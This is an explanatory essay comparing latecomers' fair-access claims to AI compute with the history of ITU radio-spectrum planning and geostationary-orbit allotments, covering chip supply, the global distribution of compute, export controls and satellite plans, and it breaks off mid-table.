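# Fair access to AI compute: latecomers' claims, safety controls, and the record of radio spectrum, satellite orbits and nuclear technology

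## What AI compute is and what latecomers claim

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and American companies own most of those chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its licensing policy for one of them, the H200 from the American designer Nvidia, requires proof that exports to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers, according to the *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI chips, models and spending. The policy therefore gives US customers priority over Chinese companies, even those that can pay for the chips.

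The countries that hold compute defend limits on it mainly on grounds of security and safety. Countries that came late to advanced AI answer that they need a fair share. Latecomers, meaning countries that seek a resource after others have taken or built most of it, have made such equity claims before, demanding access on grounds of fairness regardless of what they can pay or already own. They made these claims over radio frequencies, nuclear technology and satellite orbits, above all the ring over the equator where a satellite moves with the Earth's rotation and stays above one spot. Those disputes left a record of what latecomers asked for and what they got.

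### What the chips do

An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until its outputs improve. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working in sync for weeks. To run a model, which is called inference, an operator keeps the parameters fixed and uses them to compute an answer to each request. Both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these at once.

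Training AI models and running them (inference) put different loads on a country's infrastructure. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes how a training cluster can need hundreds of megawatts, with swings in power draw that strain the grid. Inference runs around the clock, and its demand for energy, water and network capacity grows with use.

The difference between training a model and running one matters to latecomers because a country with a modest number of chips can run a model that someone else has trained. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes far more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if trends held, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts of power.

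### Why there is not enough of it

TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly every advanced AI chip, whichever company designed it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the other bottlenecks. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that etch the finest features. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these companies expands production. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the industry.

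The slowest step in making AI chips changes over time. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest chip designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory) and over 90% of its fast memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. Nobody publishes these shares, so Epoch derived them from TSMC's revenue, Micron's market estimates, analysts' reports on packaging lines and company accounts, and ran simulations to account for uncertainty in the inputs. Each input could be off by a fair margin, but such errors are unlikely to close the gap between 90% and 12%. A government that subsidised an ordinary advanced chip plant in 2025 would therefore have added capacity at a step that was not the slowest.

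AI compute also needs a lot of electricity. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of some tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. A country with a weak grid cannot run many chips even if it gets them for free.

Money is the most obvious limit. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022. The newer chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, but only buyers who could afford the quantities involved benefited. At the 2022 price, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings. *Compute as Power* (Connerly 2026), a report on a conference about sharing compute in the Global South, reports that India has committed $1.3 billion to AI initiatives, including shared compute. If India spent all of that on such chips, it would get about 38,000. Yearly capital spending on AI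 worldwide is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. A country that buys chips once and then stops will see its share of the world total shrink within a year or two, even if all its chips still work.

### Who has it

The best recent figures come from a database that Epoch AI opened in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states, Africa and Latin America, has roughly 18%. The gap is widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) gives the US share of compute added in the first half of 2026 as 78%. China's share is about 18% by number of chips but about 10% by computing power, because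 Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips.

Epoch AI built the estimate from customs records, using the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and added figures for domestic production. Customs records are least reliable for smuggled goods. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, serves as a common unit). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. These figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers use over a network, known as remote access.

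Other counts cover large installations instead of shipments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave the United States about 75% of the performance in its dataset and China 15%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working with similar data, treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds because the figures include only verified systems and China discloses little. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026. The listed sites together equal about 27% of the compute now in service, so the list omits most of the world's chips, and it includes some unfinished sites.

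These numbers agree fairly well, but Epoch AI supplied or helped to produce the data behind all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate than it seems.

In 2025 Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford went through the public offerings of nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies and listed their cloud regions (clusters of large data centres that work together). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132, spread across 33 countries (32 according to The Decoder), had AI chips. Twenty-four of the 33 countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips for running models. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. An earlier pilot by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found 187 cloud regions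 in 39 economies in 2023, but that count includes regions without AI chips.

The Oxford census found similar numbers of AI-equipped regions in the United States (26), China (22) and the European Union (27), but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The census counts a region once whether it contains a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. It also leaves out private data centres and small local providers, which may matter a good deal in countries where it found no AI-equipped regions.

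A country can also host compute without controlling it. American companies operated 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. US and Chinese law can compel a company to hand over data it stores abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same distinction for the whole industry. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Companies based in Vietnam hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. In their view, neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough on its own to give a government control.

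Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But owners often rent out their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. The common unit of compute rates a chip by its top speed at low-precision arithmetic and ignores memory and the links between chips, which often determine how well the chip runs a model. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by an index that includes these factors, against 2.6 times for raw compute.

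No single figure measures a country's access to compute. A government can have chips on its soil that it does not control, or have no chips but rent a reliable supply of compute.

### What latecomers ask for

People who speak of fair access to compute may want any of several things, and it makes a large difference which.

The most demanding claim is for a reserved share, a part of the resource set aside for a country in advance, whether or not it can use it yet. Satellite law contains such shares. For compute, a reserved share would mean a standing quota of chips or computing time, and others who had planned to use those chips would have to give them up.

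Latecomers also ask for help in building capacity, in the form of money, hardware, power supply and trained people. Chips alone would not be enough. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point out that only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, against 67% worldwide, and that skilled researchers tend to leave for richer countries. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET argue that full self-sufficiency in AI is out of reach for most nations, for economic and technical reasons. The speakers Connerly heard liked the idea of several countries pooling their money and building together, but noted that without rules on membership, contributions and allocation, the largest contributors could dictate who gets what.

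A third claim is for use of the finished service, either time on somebody else's chips or a subscription to somebody else's model. A holder gives up the least by granting this and can most easily take it back. CSET's researchers note that access from a foreign supplier can come with conditions, or end, when politics shift. Companies now sell "sovereign" versions of their services to governments worried about this. Stanford HAI, a research institute, surveyed such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and concluded that they increase domestic control but often rearrange the dependence instead of ending it.

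Finally, latecomers ask for a voice in making the rules. Okolo and Raji object that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are becoming world standards although most of the countries they call the Global Majority had no part in writing them. Pakistan makes a related complaint in its warning about gatekeeping, which belongs with the proposals to slow frontier AI. Holders can grant latecomers a voice without giving up any chips, so one might expect them to grant it first. Whether a voice is worth much by itself is disputed. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that whoever controls the compute can ignore rules that aren't backed by computing capacity, and recommends a small pooled stock as a fallback. Connerly's speakers add that researchers without affordable compute cannot test or audit the systems they would like to regulate.

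A holder of AI compute can respond to a latecomer's demand for a reserved share by offering cheap cloud credits and calling that fair access. Unless the different claims are distinguished, it is hard to tell whether the latecomer got what it asked for.

### Why holders restrict it

A government may restrict compute to keep a military advantage, to keep a commercial one, or to prevent serious harm, such as an accident with a very capable model or the misuse of one. Restrictions of the last kind are safety-motivated. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) bases its argument on advantage, claiming that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have a short time to pull ahead.

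One measure can serve all of these aims because the chips are general-purpose. The same cluster can train a model for weapons design, a profitable office assistant, or a system too dangerous to release, so denying a country the cluster slows work on all three. An official could therefore sign the same export rule out of concern for safety alone or for market share alone, and a latecomer could not tell from the rule which motive was behind it.

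A rule's details sometimes hint at its purpose. Several governments place extra duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Such a rule can bind a government's own companies, as one would expect if the worry is harm, whereas an export control (a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad) falls on foreigners. Whom a rule binds is a rough test of its purpose, since a government may sincerely trust its own companies more than foreign ones. The H200 condition is easier to interpret. Whether American customers have enough chips has no bearing on what a Chinese buyer might do with one, so the condition looks commercial, though its defenders could reply that the lead of American AI companies is itself a security interest.

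### Four questions for each case

Whether latecomers gained a legal right to access and whether they could use it are separate questions. A right to a frequency is of little use to a country without a satellite, and a right to chips is of little use to a country without a power station to run them.

Whether a resource is used or left idle matters more for compute than for most resources, because chips become outdated. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A chip that spends those years waiting for a grid connection can still run smaller models, but it has missed the period when it could have trained frontier models. An orbital slot does not become outdated in this way while it is empty.

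The AI regions that the Oxford census found in Brazil and South Africa serve local customers, but all of them belong to foreign companies, the only kind the census covered. A country can have access to AI compute while the profit goes abroad.

Whether the restriction held is a matter of degree. Smugglers may have supplied a third of China's compute, but China still has only about a tenth of the world's. A restriction can also stop a customer from importing a chip without stopping them from renting the same chip in another country.

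## Radio frequencies: registration, priority and the demand for planned shares

Governments have divided up radio frequencies by treaty since 1906, which makes radio the oldest of these cases. Countries that came late to radio faced a first-come, first-served rule, which protects whoever registers a frequency first and requires later users to accommodate them. The latecomers asked instead for planned shares, which they got for television but not for short-wave broadcasting.

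### Why frequencies run short

A frequency is the number of times a radio wave oscillates each second, and a receiver picks out a station by tuning to its frequency. When two stations on the same frequency both reach a receiver, the signals mix and the listener may not be able to make out either. The international rules call interference harmful when it endangers a safety service such as air navigation, or when it seriously degrades, blocks or repeatedly interrupts a service operating within the rules.

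Only a limited number of radio stations can transmit in the same area at the same time without interfering with each other. The limit depends on how far the waves travel and how good the equipment is. A television station in Lima does not disturb one on the same channel in Nairobi, so both cities can use every channel. Transmitting does not use a frequency up, and time when it goes unused cannot be saved for later.

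The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency whose treaties govern radio frequencies and the satellite orbits tied to them. Article 44 of its constitution, reprinted in ITU's *Development and deployment of international public telecommunications via satellite in developing countries* (2023), describes frequencies as "limited natural resources". Under the article, members should use these frequencies so that all countries can have equitable access, taking into account the special needs of developing countries. The ITU cannot force a government to comply. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Radiofrequency Use and Management* (1982), a study for the US Congress, most governments follow the ITU's arrangements because they want their own stations free of interference.

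### How a station gets its protection

ITU's *WARC HFBC-87* lists the Berlin conference of 1906 under maritime radio alone. The Washington conference of 1927 covered all radio services and drew up a table of allocations, which assigns bands of frequencies to kinds of use, such as broadcasting or aviation. The table does not determine which country may use a particular frequency within a band. For that, governments relied on an international office in Berne, which listed the frequencies they reported without checking them. An early date on the list helped in a dispute, though the date's legal weight was unclear.

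A 1947 conference in Atlantic City created the International Frequency Registration Board to check what governments reported. The *International Radio Regulations 1947* have separate sections on notifying a frequency, examining the notice, recording it, reviewing the findings and cancelling an entry.

A government assigns a frequency to a station and sends in a notice with the technical details. Examiners check the notice against the table of allocations and calculate whether the new station would probably cause harmful interference to any station already in the register. If the notice passes, they record it with its date, and other governments then have to respect it. If it fails, the government can change the design or negotiate with the country that holds the earlier entry. It can also operate the station at its own risk, but must stop if it disturbs the earlier station. An ITU office,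 the Radiocommunication Bureau, now does the board's work.

Priority comes from the examination. Suppose one country recorded a station in 1950 and a neighbour wants to open another on the same frequency in 1975. The neighbour has to find a different frequency, cut its power or turn its antenna away, and the first country owes it nothing in return. The first station has priority because it was recorded earlier, not because anyone decided it was more useful.

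### The objection of 1979

Many of the countries that later complained were not yet states when the register began. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 65 nations and seven groups of colonies at the 1947 conference, and 142 nations and no colonies at the 1979 world radio conference, which was the first general revision of the rules in twenty years. By then about two-thirds of the ITU's 155 members were developing countries, and each member had one vote.

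They argued that rules that treat everyone alike on paper favour whoever had money and industry early. Levy (1984), in *Institutional Perspectives on the Allocation of Space Orbital Resources*, quotes Srirangan, an adviser to the Indian government, who asked why a late entrant with few resources should bear the cost of protecting earlier networks if it has an equal right of access. Srirangan was writing about satellites, but the argument applies to any register that gives priority to earlier entries.

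Some of the figures used in the debate are doubtful. One claim was that the United States and the Soviet Union, with 15% of the world's population, used half of the broadcast spectrum. The two countries had about 490 million of the world's 4.4 billion people in 1979, or 11%, so the claim overstated their share of population, which made the imbalance look smaller. The figure of half is doubtful because stations in different regions can share a frequency, so one country's use does not automatically reduce another's, and national shares need not add up to 100%. A count of transmitters might produce such a figure, but the two countries also covered nearly a quarter of the world's land outside Antarctica, and large territories need more transmitters.

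According to another figure, citizens of seven advanced countries owned 90% of the broadcasting industry. This figure concerns ownership rather than frequencies, and it is hard to reconcile with the Office of Technology Assessment's observation that most countries kept their communication systems in government or public hands.

Defenders of priority replied that nobody had been refused under it. This claim is best documented for satellites. Levy, citing a 1981 ITU technical report, wrote that no government seeking a place in geostationary orbit for an ordinary communications satellite system had failed to get one. This doesn't show what the place cost, which was Srirangan's complaint, and it leaves out countries that never applied because they had nothing to put there.

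Hudson reported in *Access to Information Resources* in the mid-1980s that over half the world's people lived in countries with less than one telephone per hundred inhabitants. Developing countries were investing about $8 billion a year in telecommunications and needed at least $4 billion more for minimal access. For the poorest of them, lack of money was probably a bigger obstacle than the priority rule.

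Still, the latecomers made some gains at the 1979 conference. It widened the bands set aside for short-wave broadcasting by a third, from 2,350 to 3,130 kilohertz, and called for later conferences to plan short-wave broadcasting and the use of the geostationary orbit, where latecomers wanted reserved satellite positions. Countries also entered 83 reservations, or statements that they would not be bound by particular decisions. Berrada, who chaired the registration board, called the result a "qualified success" for developing countries. Kirby (1980) noted that the conference left most details of implementation for later.

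### Short-wave broadcasting: the plan that did not fit

Short waves reflect off the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere, and return to the ground hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. One transmitter can therefore cover a large country without relay stations. Kirby reported that developing countries at the 1979 conference wanted this part of the spectrum for domestic communications, while other governments used it to broadcast abroad.

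A conference in 1984 set out a method for fitting every country's needs into a plan calculated by computer. Each government would state its transmitter's location, the area it wanted to reach, its transmission hours and its equipment. The registration board's computer would then predict the signals at up to 911 test points around the world, choose a suitable band for each request and work out which transmissions would interfere with one another.

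The planners measured quality by how much stronger the wanted signal was than the interference. A power ratio of about 500 to 1 counted as good and 50 to 1 as marginal. Where a region was too crowded, the program first lowered the required ratio towards 50 to 1. It then suspended overlapping requests from the same country and could shorten a transmission by up to half an hour. As a last resort, it let the interference become as strong as the wanted signal.

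Washburn, Berry and Rush (1987), in *The HF Broadcasting Planning Model*, analysed the trial for the season of December 1985. For that season 95 countries had submitted 6,909 requests, about 22 for every available channel (the slice of frequencies that one station occupies). The shortage was concentrated in the lower bands, as the figures for the hour after midnight, universal time, show:

| Band | Channels needed | Channels available |
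|---|---|---|
| 6 MHz | 260 | 25 |
| 9 MHz | 182 | 40 |
| 15 MHz | 37 | 50 |
| 21 MHz | 5 | 40 |

The higher bands had spare channels, but low solar activity that season made the lower bands better for long-distance reception. In the four sample hours, the program placed between 65% and 72% of the requests. Of those it placed, only 37% had good protection from interference, and a third fell below the marginal level.

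These results also weaken the claim that nobody was refused under the priority rule. At 6 MHz, no rule could have made room for everyone. The totals probably overstate what countries needed, though, because requests were free and governments had little reason to limit them.

Washburn and colleagues tried some alternatives. One, proposed by S. Leinwoll, planned only the frequencies added in 1979 and favoured countries that requested the fewest hours. It placed 28% of requests, and the countries with the most requests still got the most places, probably because they had more chances of fitting one in. Excluding transmitters above 100 kilowatts, which might sound fairer to poor countries, reduced the share placed to 22%.

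In 1987, 116 countries met again with the results of several trial seasons, based on some 18,000 requests from about 65% of the ITU's members. Telecommunication Journal's *HF Broadcasting Conference* (1987) reports that the plans could not fit all the requests, and that most delegations also disliked how often stations had to change frequency during broadcasts. The conference rejected the system as it stood. It proposed to keep working on a plan for 40% of the short-wave broadcasting spectrum and to leave the rest to consultation between governments, with a final decision due in 1992.

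In 1997, countries finally adopted a procedure with no reserved shares. A slide in Miltchev's *Planning Procedure For HF Broadcasting* describes it to users as "Not a Plan!". Under the rules in ITU's *Seasonal planning of the HF bands allocated to the broadcasting service*, governments submit their schedules twice a year. The ITU calculates where the schedules clash and publishes the results, and the governments or their broadcasters settle the clashes among themselves, mostly in voluntary groups. According to Radio World, the largest of these groups in 2005 represented about 40 countries with 75% to 80% of short-wave broadcasts.

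The procedure is based on equal rights for all countries and gives no priority to schedules that a group has agreed in advance. Developing countries can ask the ITU to choose frequencies for them or to negotiate on their behalf. But under the rules, frequencies should stay the same from season to season as far as possible, which suits established broadcasters.

### Television: the Geneva plan of 2006

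The planning of digital television and radio for Europe, Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia went much better. It covered 174 to 230 MHz (VHF) and 470 to 862 MHz (UHF), and 118 countries submitted requests. *GE06*, by O'Leary, Puigrefagut and Sami, describes the process from inside the European Broadcasting Union, which wrote the planning software.

Planners ran the software twice between a preparatory session in 2004 and the main conference, and four more times during the five-week conference. After each run, governments looked at which requests had not fitted, changed their requests and talked to their neighbours. The software placed 64.6% of VHF requests and 73.9% of UHF requests in the first run at the conference, and 92.9% and 98.0% in the last.

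Part of this improvement came from governments cutting their requests, by 15% in VHF and about 10% in UHF. If the software had placed no more requests than it did in the first run, those cuts alone would have raised the shares only to about 76% and 82%. The rest came from agreements between countries. Neighbours declared that two stations could share a channel because mountains stood between them, or because one would reduce its power in a certain direction. Some, mostly in regions where governments had not coordinated beforehand, agreed to accept more interference than the original standard allowed.

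The final percentages make the plan look slightly better than it was, because some entries depend on conditions that neighbouring countries still had to work out. The ITU does not publish those conditions, so a broadcaster has to ask its own government for them.

O'Leary and colleagues estimate that most European countries got enough UHF frequencies for seven nationwide sets of digital television channels, plus one set in VHF and three national layers of digital radio. Such comparable coverage is close to the reserved shares that latecomers had asked for in 1979. The estimate covers only Europe. Elsewhere the evidence is the share of requests met, and a country that asked for little could get all of it and still have less than its neighbours. An ITU planning group noted in December 2005 that it was having trouble building the principle of equitable access into the software, so any equality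 in the plan probably came more from the negotiations than from the algorithm.

### Why one plan failed and the other worked

The distance the waves travel probably matters most. Television signals fade within a few hundred kilometres, so a country competes for channels mainly with its neighbours, and countries farther away can reuse them. The television plan could therefore be built from many small agreements between neighbours. A short-wave station may disturb listeners on another continent, and the usable frequencies change with the time of day, the season and solar activity, so a short-wave plan had to satisfy most of the world at once, and again every season.

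Television and short-wave broadcasting also differed in the kind of demand they created. A government planning television wants to cover its own territory, which gives a common measure of need and an upper limit. International short-wave broadcasters want to reach people in other countries, and many of them want the same listeners at the same time of the evening. For short-wave, it is much harder to say what an equal share would be, or when a country has enough.

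The Geneva planners also had more capacity to share out. ITU News' *Landmark digitization framework agreed* (2006) puts digital broadcasting at about six times the efficiency of analogue, so established broadcasters could make room for others and still gain channels. Delegates left existing analogue stations out of the main calculation and agreed to protect them only during the changeover. They set 17 June 2015 as the end of almost all analogue broadcasting in the area, with an extension to 2020 for some VHF services in Africa.

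Short wave also had a technical remedy, single-sideband transmission, which sends only one of the two mirror-image halves of an ordinary radio signal. In a test by Washburn and colleagues on one crowded band, it cut the spectrum needed to meet all requests from 790 to 495 kilohertz, but only if every station switched and listeners had receivers designed for it. The 1987 conference set a target of dropping the older kind of signal by the end of 2015, but the current short-wave rules still allow it.

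## The geostationary orbit: from first come, first served to reserved places

The developing countries that pressed for planning in 1979 wanted it above all for the geostationary orbit, the ring over the equator. They succeeded, and since 1988 almost every ITU member has held a place on the ring, with frequencies to go with it, whether or not it owns a satellite, though few have used theirs.

### Why a satellite can stand still

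The higher a satellite flies, the longer it takes to circle the Earth. A few hundred kilometres up, an orbit takes about an hour and a half, while the Moon, at 384,000 km, takes 27 days. At one height in between, an orbit takes exactly as long as one turn of the Earth, which is 23 hours, 56 minutes and 4 seconds. By Kepler's third law, the cube of the orbit's radius equals μT²/4π², where T is the time per orbit (86,164 seconds) and μ measures the strength of the Earth's gravity (398,600 km³/s²). This gives a radius of 42,164 km from the Earth's centre, or about 35,786 km above the ground.

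A satellite at that height, moving east in a circle directly over the equator, keeps pace with the ground and appears fixed in the sky. According to Copiz's *Scarcity in Space*, operators like this orbit because ground antennas don't have to follow the satellite, the link is continuous, and one satellite has 42% of the Earth's surface in view, so three can connect most of the inhabited world.

The ring is about 265,000 km long, so one degree spans roughly 736 km and collisions are a minor worry. Operators can hold a satellite within a tenth of a degree of its place. If that precision were the only limit, the ring would have room for 1,800 satellites.

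Radio interference sets a much tighter limit. A dish on the ground collects signals from a narrow cone of sky, and if two satellites using the same frequency are inside it, the receiver picks up both. As a rule of thumb, the width of the cone in degrees is 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. At 11 GHz the wavelength is 2.7 cm, so a dish 2.7 m across has a cone 0.7 degrees wide, and a 60 cm dish has a cone about 3 degrees wide.

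With three degrees between neighbouring satellites, the ring has 360 ÷ 3 = 120 positions for each frequency band. Two degrees gives 180, and one degree gives 360. Better antennas allow closer spacing and so create more positions. Levy records that American regulators took advantage of this in the early 1980s, when they drew up two successive lists of positions for domestic satellites and spaced the satellites on the second list much more closely. But closer spacing means that each user needs a larger or more precise dish, which matters to a country that wants thousands of cheap ones.

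These totals are only a rough guide to scarcity. Two satellites can share a position and a frequency if their beams fall on distant countries, which raises the number. But a country can use only the part of the ring well above its horizon, so Canada, the United States and Mexico all want much the same stretch. Frequencies also differ in value. According to Levy, the serious congestion of the early 1980s was in part of the band around 6 and 4 GHz, where equipment was cheap and the atmosphere interferes little with signals.

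### Equal rights in the treaties

In 1963, a few months after the first satellite reached a 24-hour orbit, an ITU conference in Geneva set aside the first large blocks of frequencies for satellites. Delegates recommended that all countries share the new frequencies on principles of justice and equity. In practice, they kept the system used for ground radio, which recorded frequency use in a register and gave priority to earlier users.

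A 1971 conference worked out the procedure for geostationary satellites. A government sends the ITU a filing, a notice of a planned satellite network, and then negotiates with every government whose earlier network the new one might disturb. At the time, only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch communications satellites into geostationary orbit. Cahill's *Give Me My Space* reports that the same conference adopted a resolution classing frequencies and orbits as a limited resource and giving all countries equal rights to use them. Early registration was not supposed to block other countries' systems. But the resolution lacked the procedure's dates and interference calculations, so in any particular negotiation the country with the earlier date had the advantage.

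In 1973 members wrote equitable access into the ITU's convention. They tied it to each country's needs and technical facilities, which left a country without facilities with a weak claim. In Nairobi in 1982 they replaced those criteria with the special needs of developing countries and the geographical situation of particular countries. That wording is now in Article 44 of the ITU's constitution.

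Cahill notes that several space agreements promise equitable access without defining it, though most governments accept that it does not have to mean equal access. Governments also disagreed about what need meant. Developing countries took it to mean economic need, while developed countries took it to mean the technical ability to use an orbital position.

### The Bogotá Declaration

At a meeting in Bogotá in December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other states on the equator instead claimed sovereignty over the parts of the ring above their territory. They said anyone who wanted to station a satellite there would need their permission. They left the parts above the high seas to humanity in common, which was most of the ring, since more than three quarters of the equator runs over water.

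The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was the legal obstacle to the equatorial states' claim, because it prohibits national appropriation of outer space by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The equatorial states answered that the treaty does not define where outer space begins. They argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it rather than part of outer space.

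The treaty did have a gap, but the argument from gravity would apply to every satellite, because all of them depend on it. The pull comes from the whole planet, not from the country underneath. Since the first launches, states had also acted as if satellites flew outside the jurisdiction of the countries below, and Cahill treats that practice as customary law.

The claim had a narrow political base because most developing countries do not lie on the equator, and it would have made them dependent on Colombia or Kenya instead of the early users. The claimants also could not stop anyone from placing a satellite above them. Five months before the meeting, Indonesia had launched its first satellite under the ordinary procedure and stationed it over the Indian Ocean at 83 degrees east, outside the stretch Indonesia claimed.

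The equatorial states met again in 1982, and Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the orbit as part of the country. Other governments ignored the claim, but Cahill thinks it worked politically because it drew attention to the countries that could not yet reach the orbit. The phrase about geographical situation in the 1982 text probably comes from the claim. The claim cannot have caused the first plan, which delegates negotiated within weeks of the Bogotá meeting, because the 1971 conference had already called for one.

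### The broadcasting plan of 1977

The 1977 plan covered satellites that broadcast television directly to homes, in bands around 12 GHz. It applied to Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and countries in the Americas agreed on their own plan in 1983. Each country received an orbital position, a set of channels and a beam drawn to fit its territory. Countries in Europe and Africa usually received five channels. The planners assumed home dishes of about 90 cm and spaced the orbital positions six degrees apart.

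That spacing gives only 60 positions, far fewer than the number of countries, so countries had to share them by using different channels or by serving areas far apart. In the plan as it stood in 2023, Burundi, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Rwanda, Syria and Tanzania still shared 11 degrees east. A conference in 2000 reworked the plan with more channels. ITU's *WRC-19 Provisional Final Acts* (2019) allow a country in Europe or Africa that replaces its entry up to ten channels of 27 MHz, and one in Asia or the Pacific up to twelve.

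Television companies wanted audiences across borders, so national beams suited them less well than they suited governments. The clearest example is Britain, where British Satellite Broadcasting started a service in 1990 on the country's five planned channels. Its rival, Sky, rented capacity on a Luxembourg satellite that covered much of western Europe and operated outside the plan. The two merged later that year, and the merged company moved its viewers to the Luxembourg satellite.

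Operators also wanted to use the planned bands, and the rules let them do so through "additional uses", which are networks with wider coverage, more power or other positions than the plan provides. ITU (2023) lists 115 such networks in the main broadcasting band for Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific as of May 2023. Luxembourg had 14, more than any other country and more than it needs to cover its own territory, which is 80 km long. Japan, the Netherlands and Papua New Guinea had nine each. No country in sub-Saharan Africa had any.

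### How silence wore the plan down

A government that wanted an additional network needed the consent of every country whose planned place it would disturb. But a country that failed to answer in time counted as having agreed, which the ITU calls implicit agreement. The ITU publishes new proposals in a circular every two weeks, and a small ministry with no satellite engineers could easily miss one.

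The effect built up over two decades. The ITU expresses a planned place's protection as a margin in decibels, where zero means interference is at the plan's limit and minus 10 means ten times the limit. In 2000 the worst margin anywhere in the plan was about minus 4. By May 2023, more than a third of the 176 national entries had at least one test point below minus 10. Uganda's margin had fallen from between 4 and 9 decibels to about minus 22, or roughly 150 times the permitted interference, so a satellite built to the plan would have been nearly useless there.

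Rich countries, including Belgium and Greece, also lost protection. But they had other ways to get satellite television, and the planned place was meant as the guarantee for countries that did not.

### The plan of 1988

The planning conference that developing countries had won in 1979 met in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988. It dealt with the fixed-satellite service, which carries telephone, data and television links between ground stations. India, Indonesia and Brazil led the call for a reserved place in orbit for every state. Levy thought these countries hoped to become regional satellite powers and were playing on the fears of poorer ones, which would do better with shared satellites.

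Delegates settled on a compromise that changed little for established users. The bands that most satellites already used stayed under first come, first served, while planning applied to newer "expansion" bands with few users. Cahill puts these at about 1% of allocated spectrum, but that understates their share of usable spectrum, since much of the rest lay at very high frequencies that few satellites could use at the time.

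The result is Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations, the ITU's treaty on frequencies. It gives each state an allotment, which is the reserved share in its purest form. As ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) sets out, an allotment consists of a nominal position on the ring, 800 MHz of bandwidth and a service area limited to the national territory. The 800 MHz applies in each direction:

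| Direction | Bands | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ground to satellite | 6,725–7,025 MHz and 12.75–13.25 GHz | 300 + 500 = 800 MHz |
| Satellite to ground | 4,500–4,800 MHz, 10.70–10.95 GHz and 11.20–11.45 GHz | 300 + 250 + 250 = 800 MHz |

That is enough for about twenty satellite channels of ordinary width. Large countries received several allotments to cover their territory, and states with overseas possessions received allotments for those too.

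Countries that already had satellites in these bands kept them. Cahill reports that the plan guaranteed access to a specific position for twenty years and that no country had to use its place. The places outlasted the twenty years, and Wang (2022), in *Introduction to BSS & FSS Plans*, told an ITU seminar that the ITU will not cancel unused entries and still protects them from interference. There is no use-it-or-lose-it rule, which would cancel or shrink a claim not used by a deadline.

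To use an allotment, a government sends the ITU the technical details of its satellite. If the satellite's power and coverage stay within the allotment's limits, the ITU converts the allotment into an assignment, which is a right to operate a particular network, and enters it in a list attached to the plan. A government that wants more power, a wider beam or an additional network goes through a longer process. The ITU calculates which allotments and networks the proposal would disturb, and the government must get the agreement of their holders and the consent of any country it wants to serve. A satellite that could earn money from a whole region therefore has to go through this longer process.

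### Who used the reserved places

By May 2023, 35 years after the conference, ten of about 175 states with an allotment had converted one. Bulgaria, France, Israel and Romania had done so in both the lower and upper bands, and Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United States in the upper bands only. Seven of the ten were European and none was African. Ten may slightly overstate how many states used their allotments, because a conversion is an entry in a list and does not prove that a satellite flew.

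ITU's tables for that month show a good deal of other activity in the same bands:

| | Lower bands (4–7 GHz) | Upper bands (10–13 GHz) |
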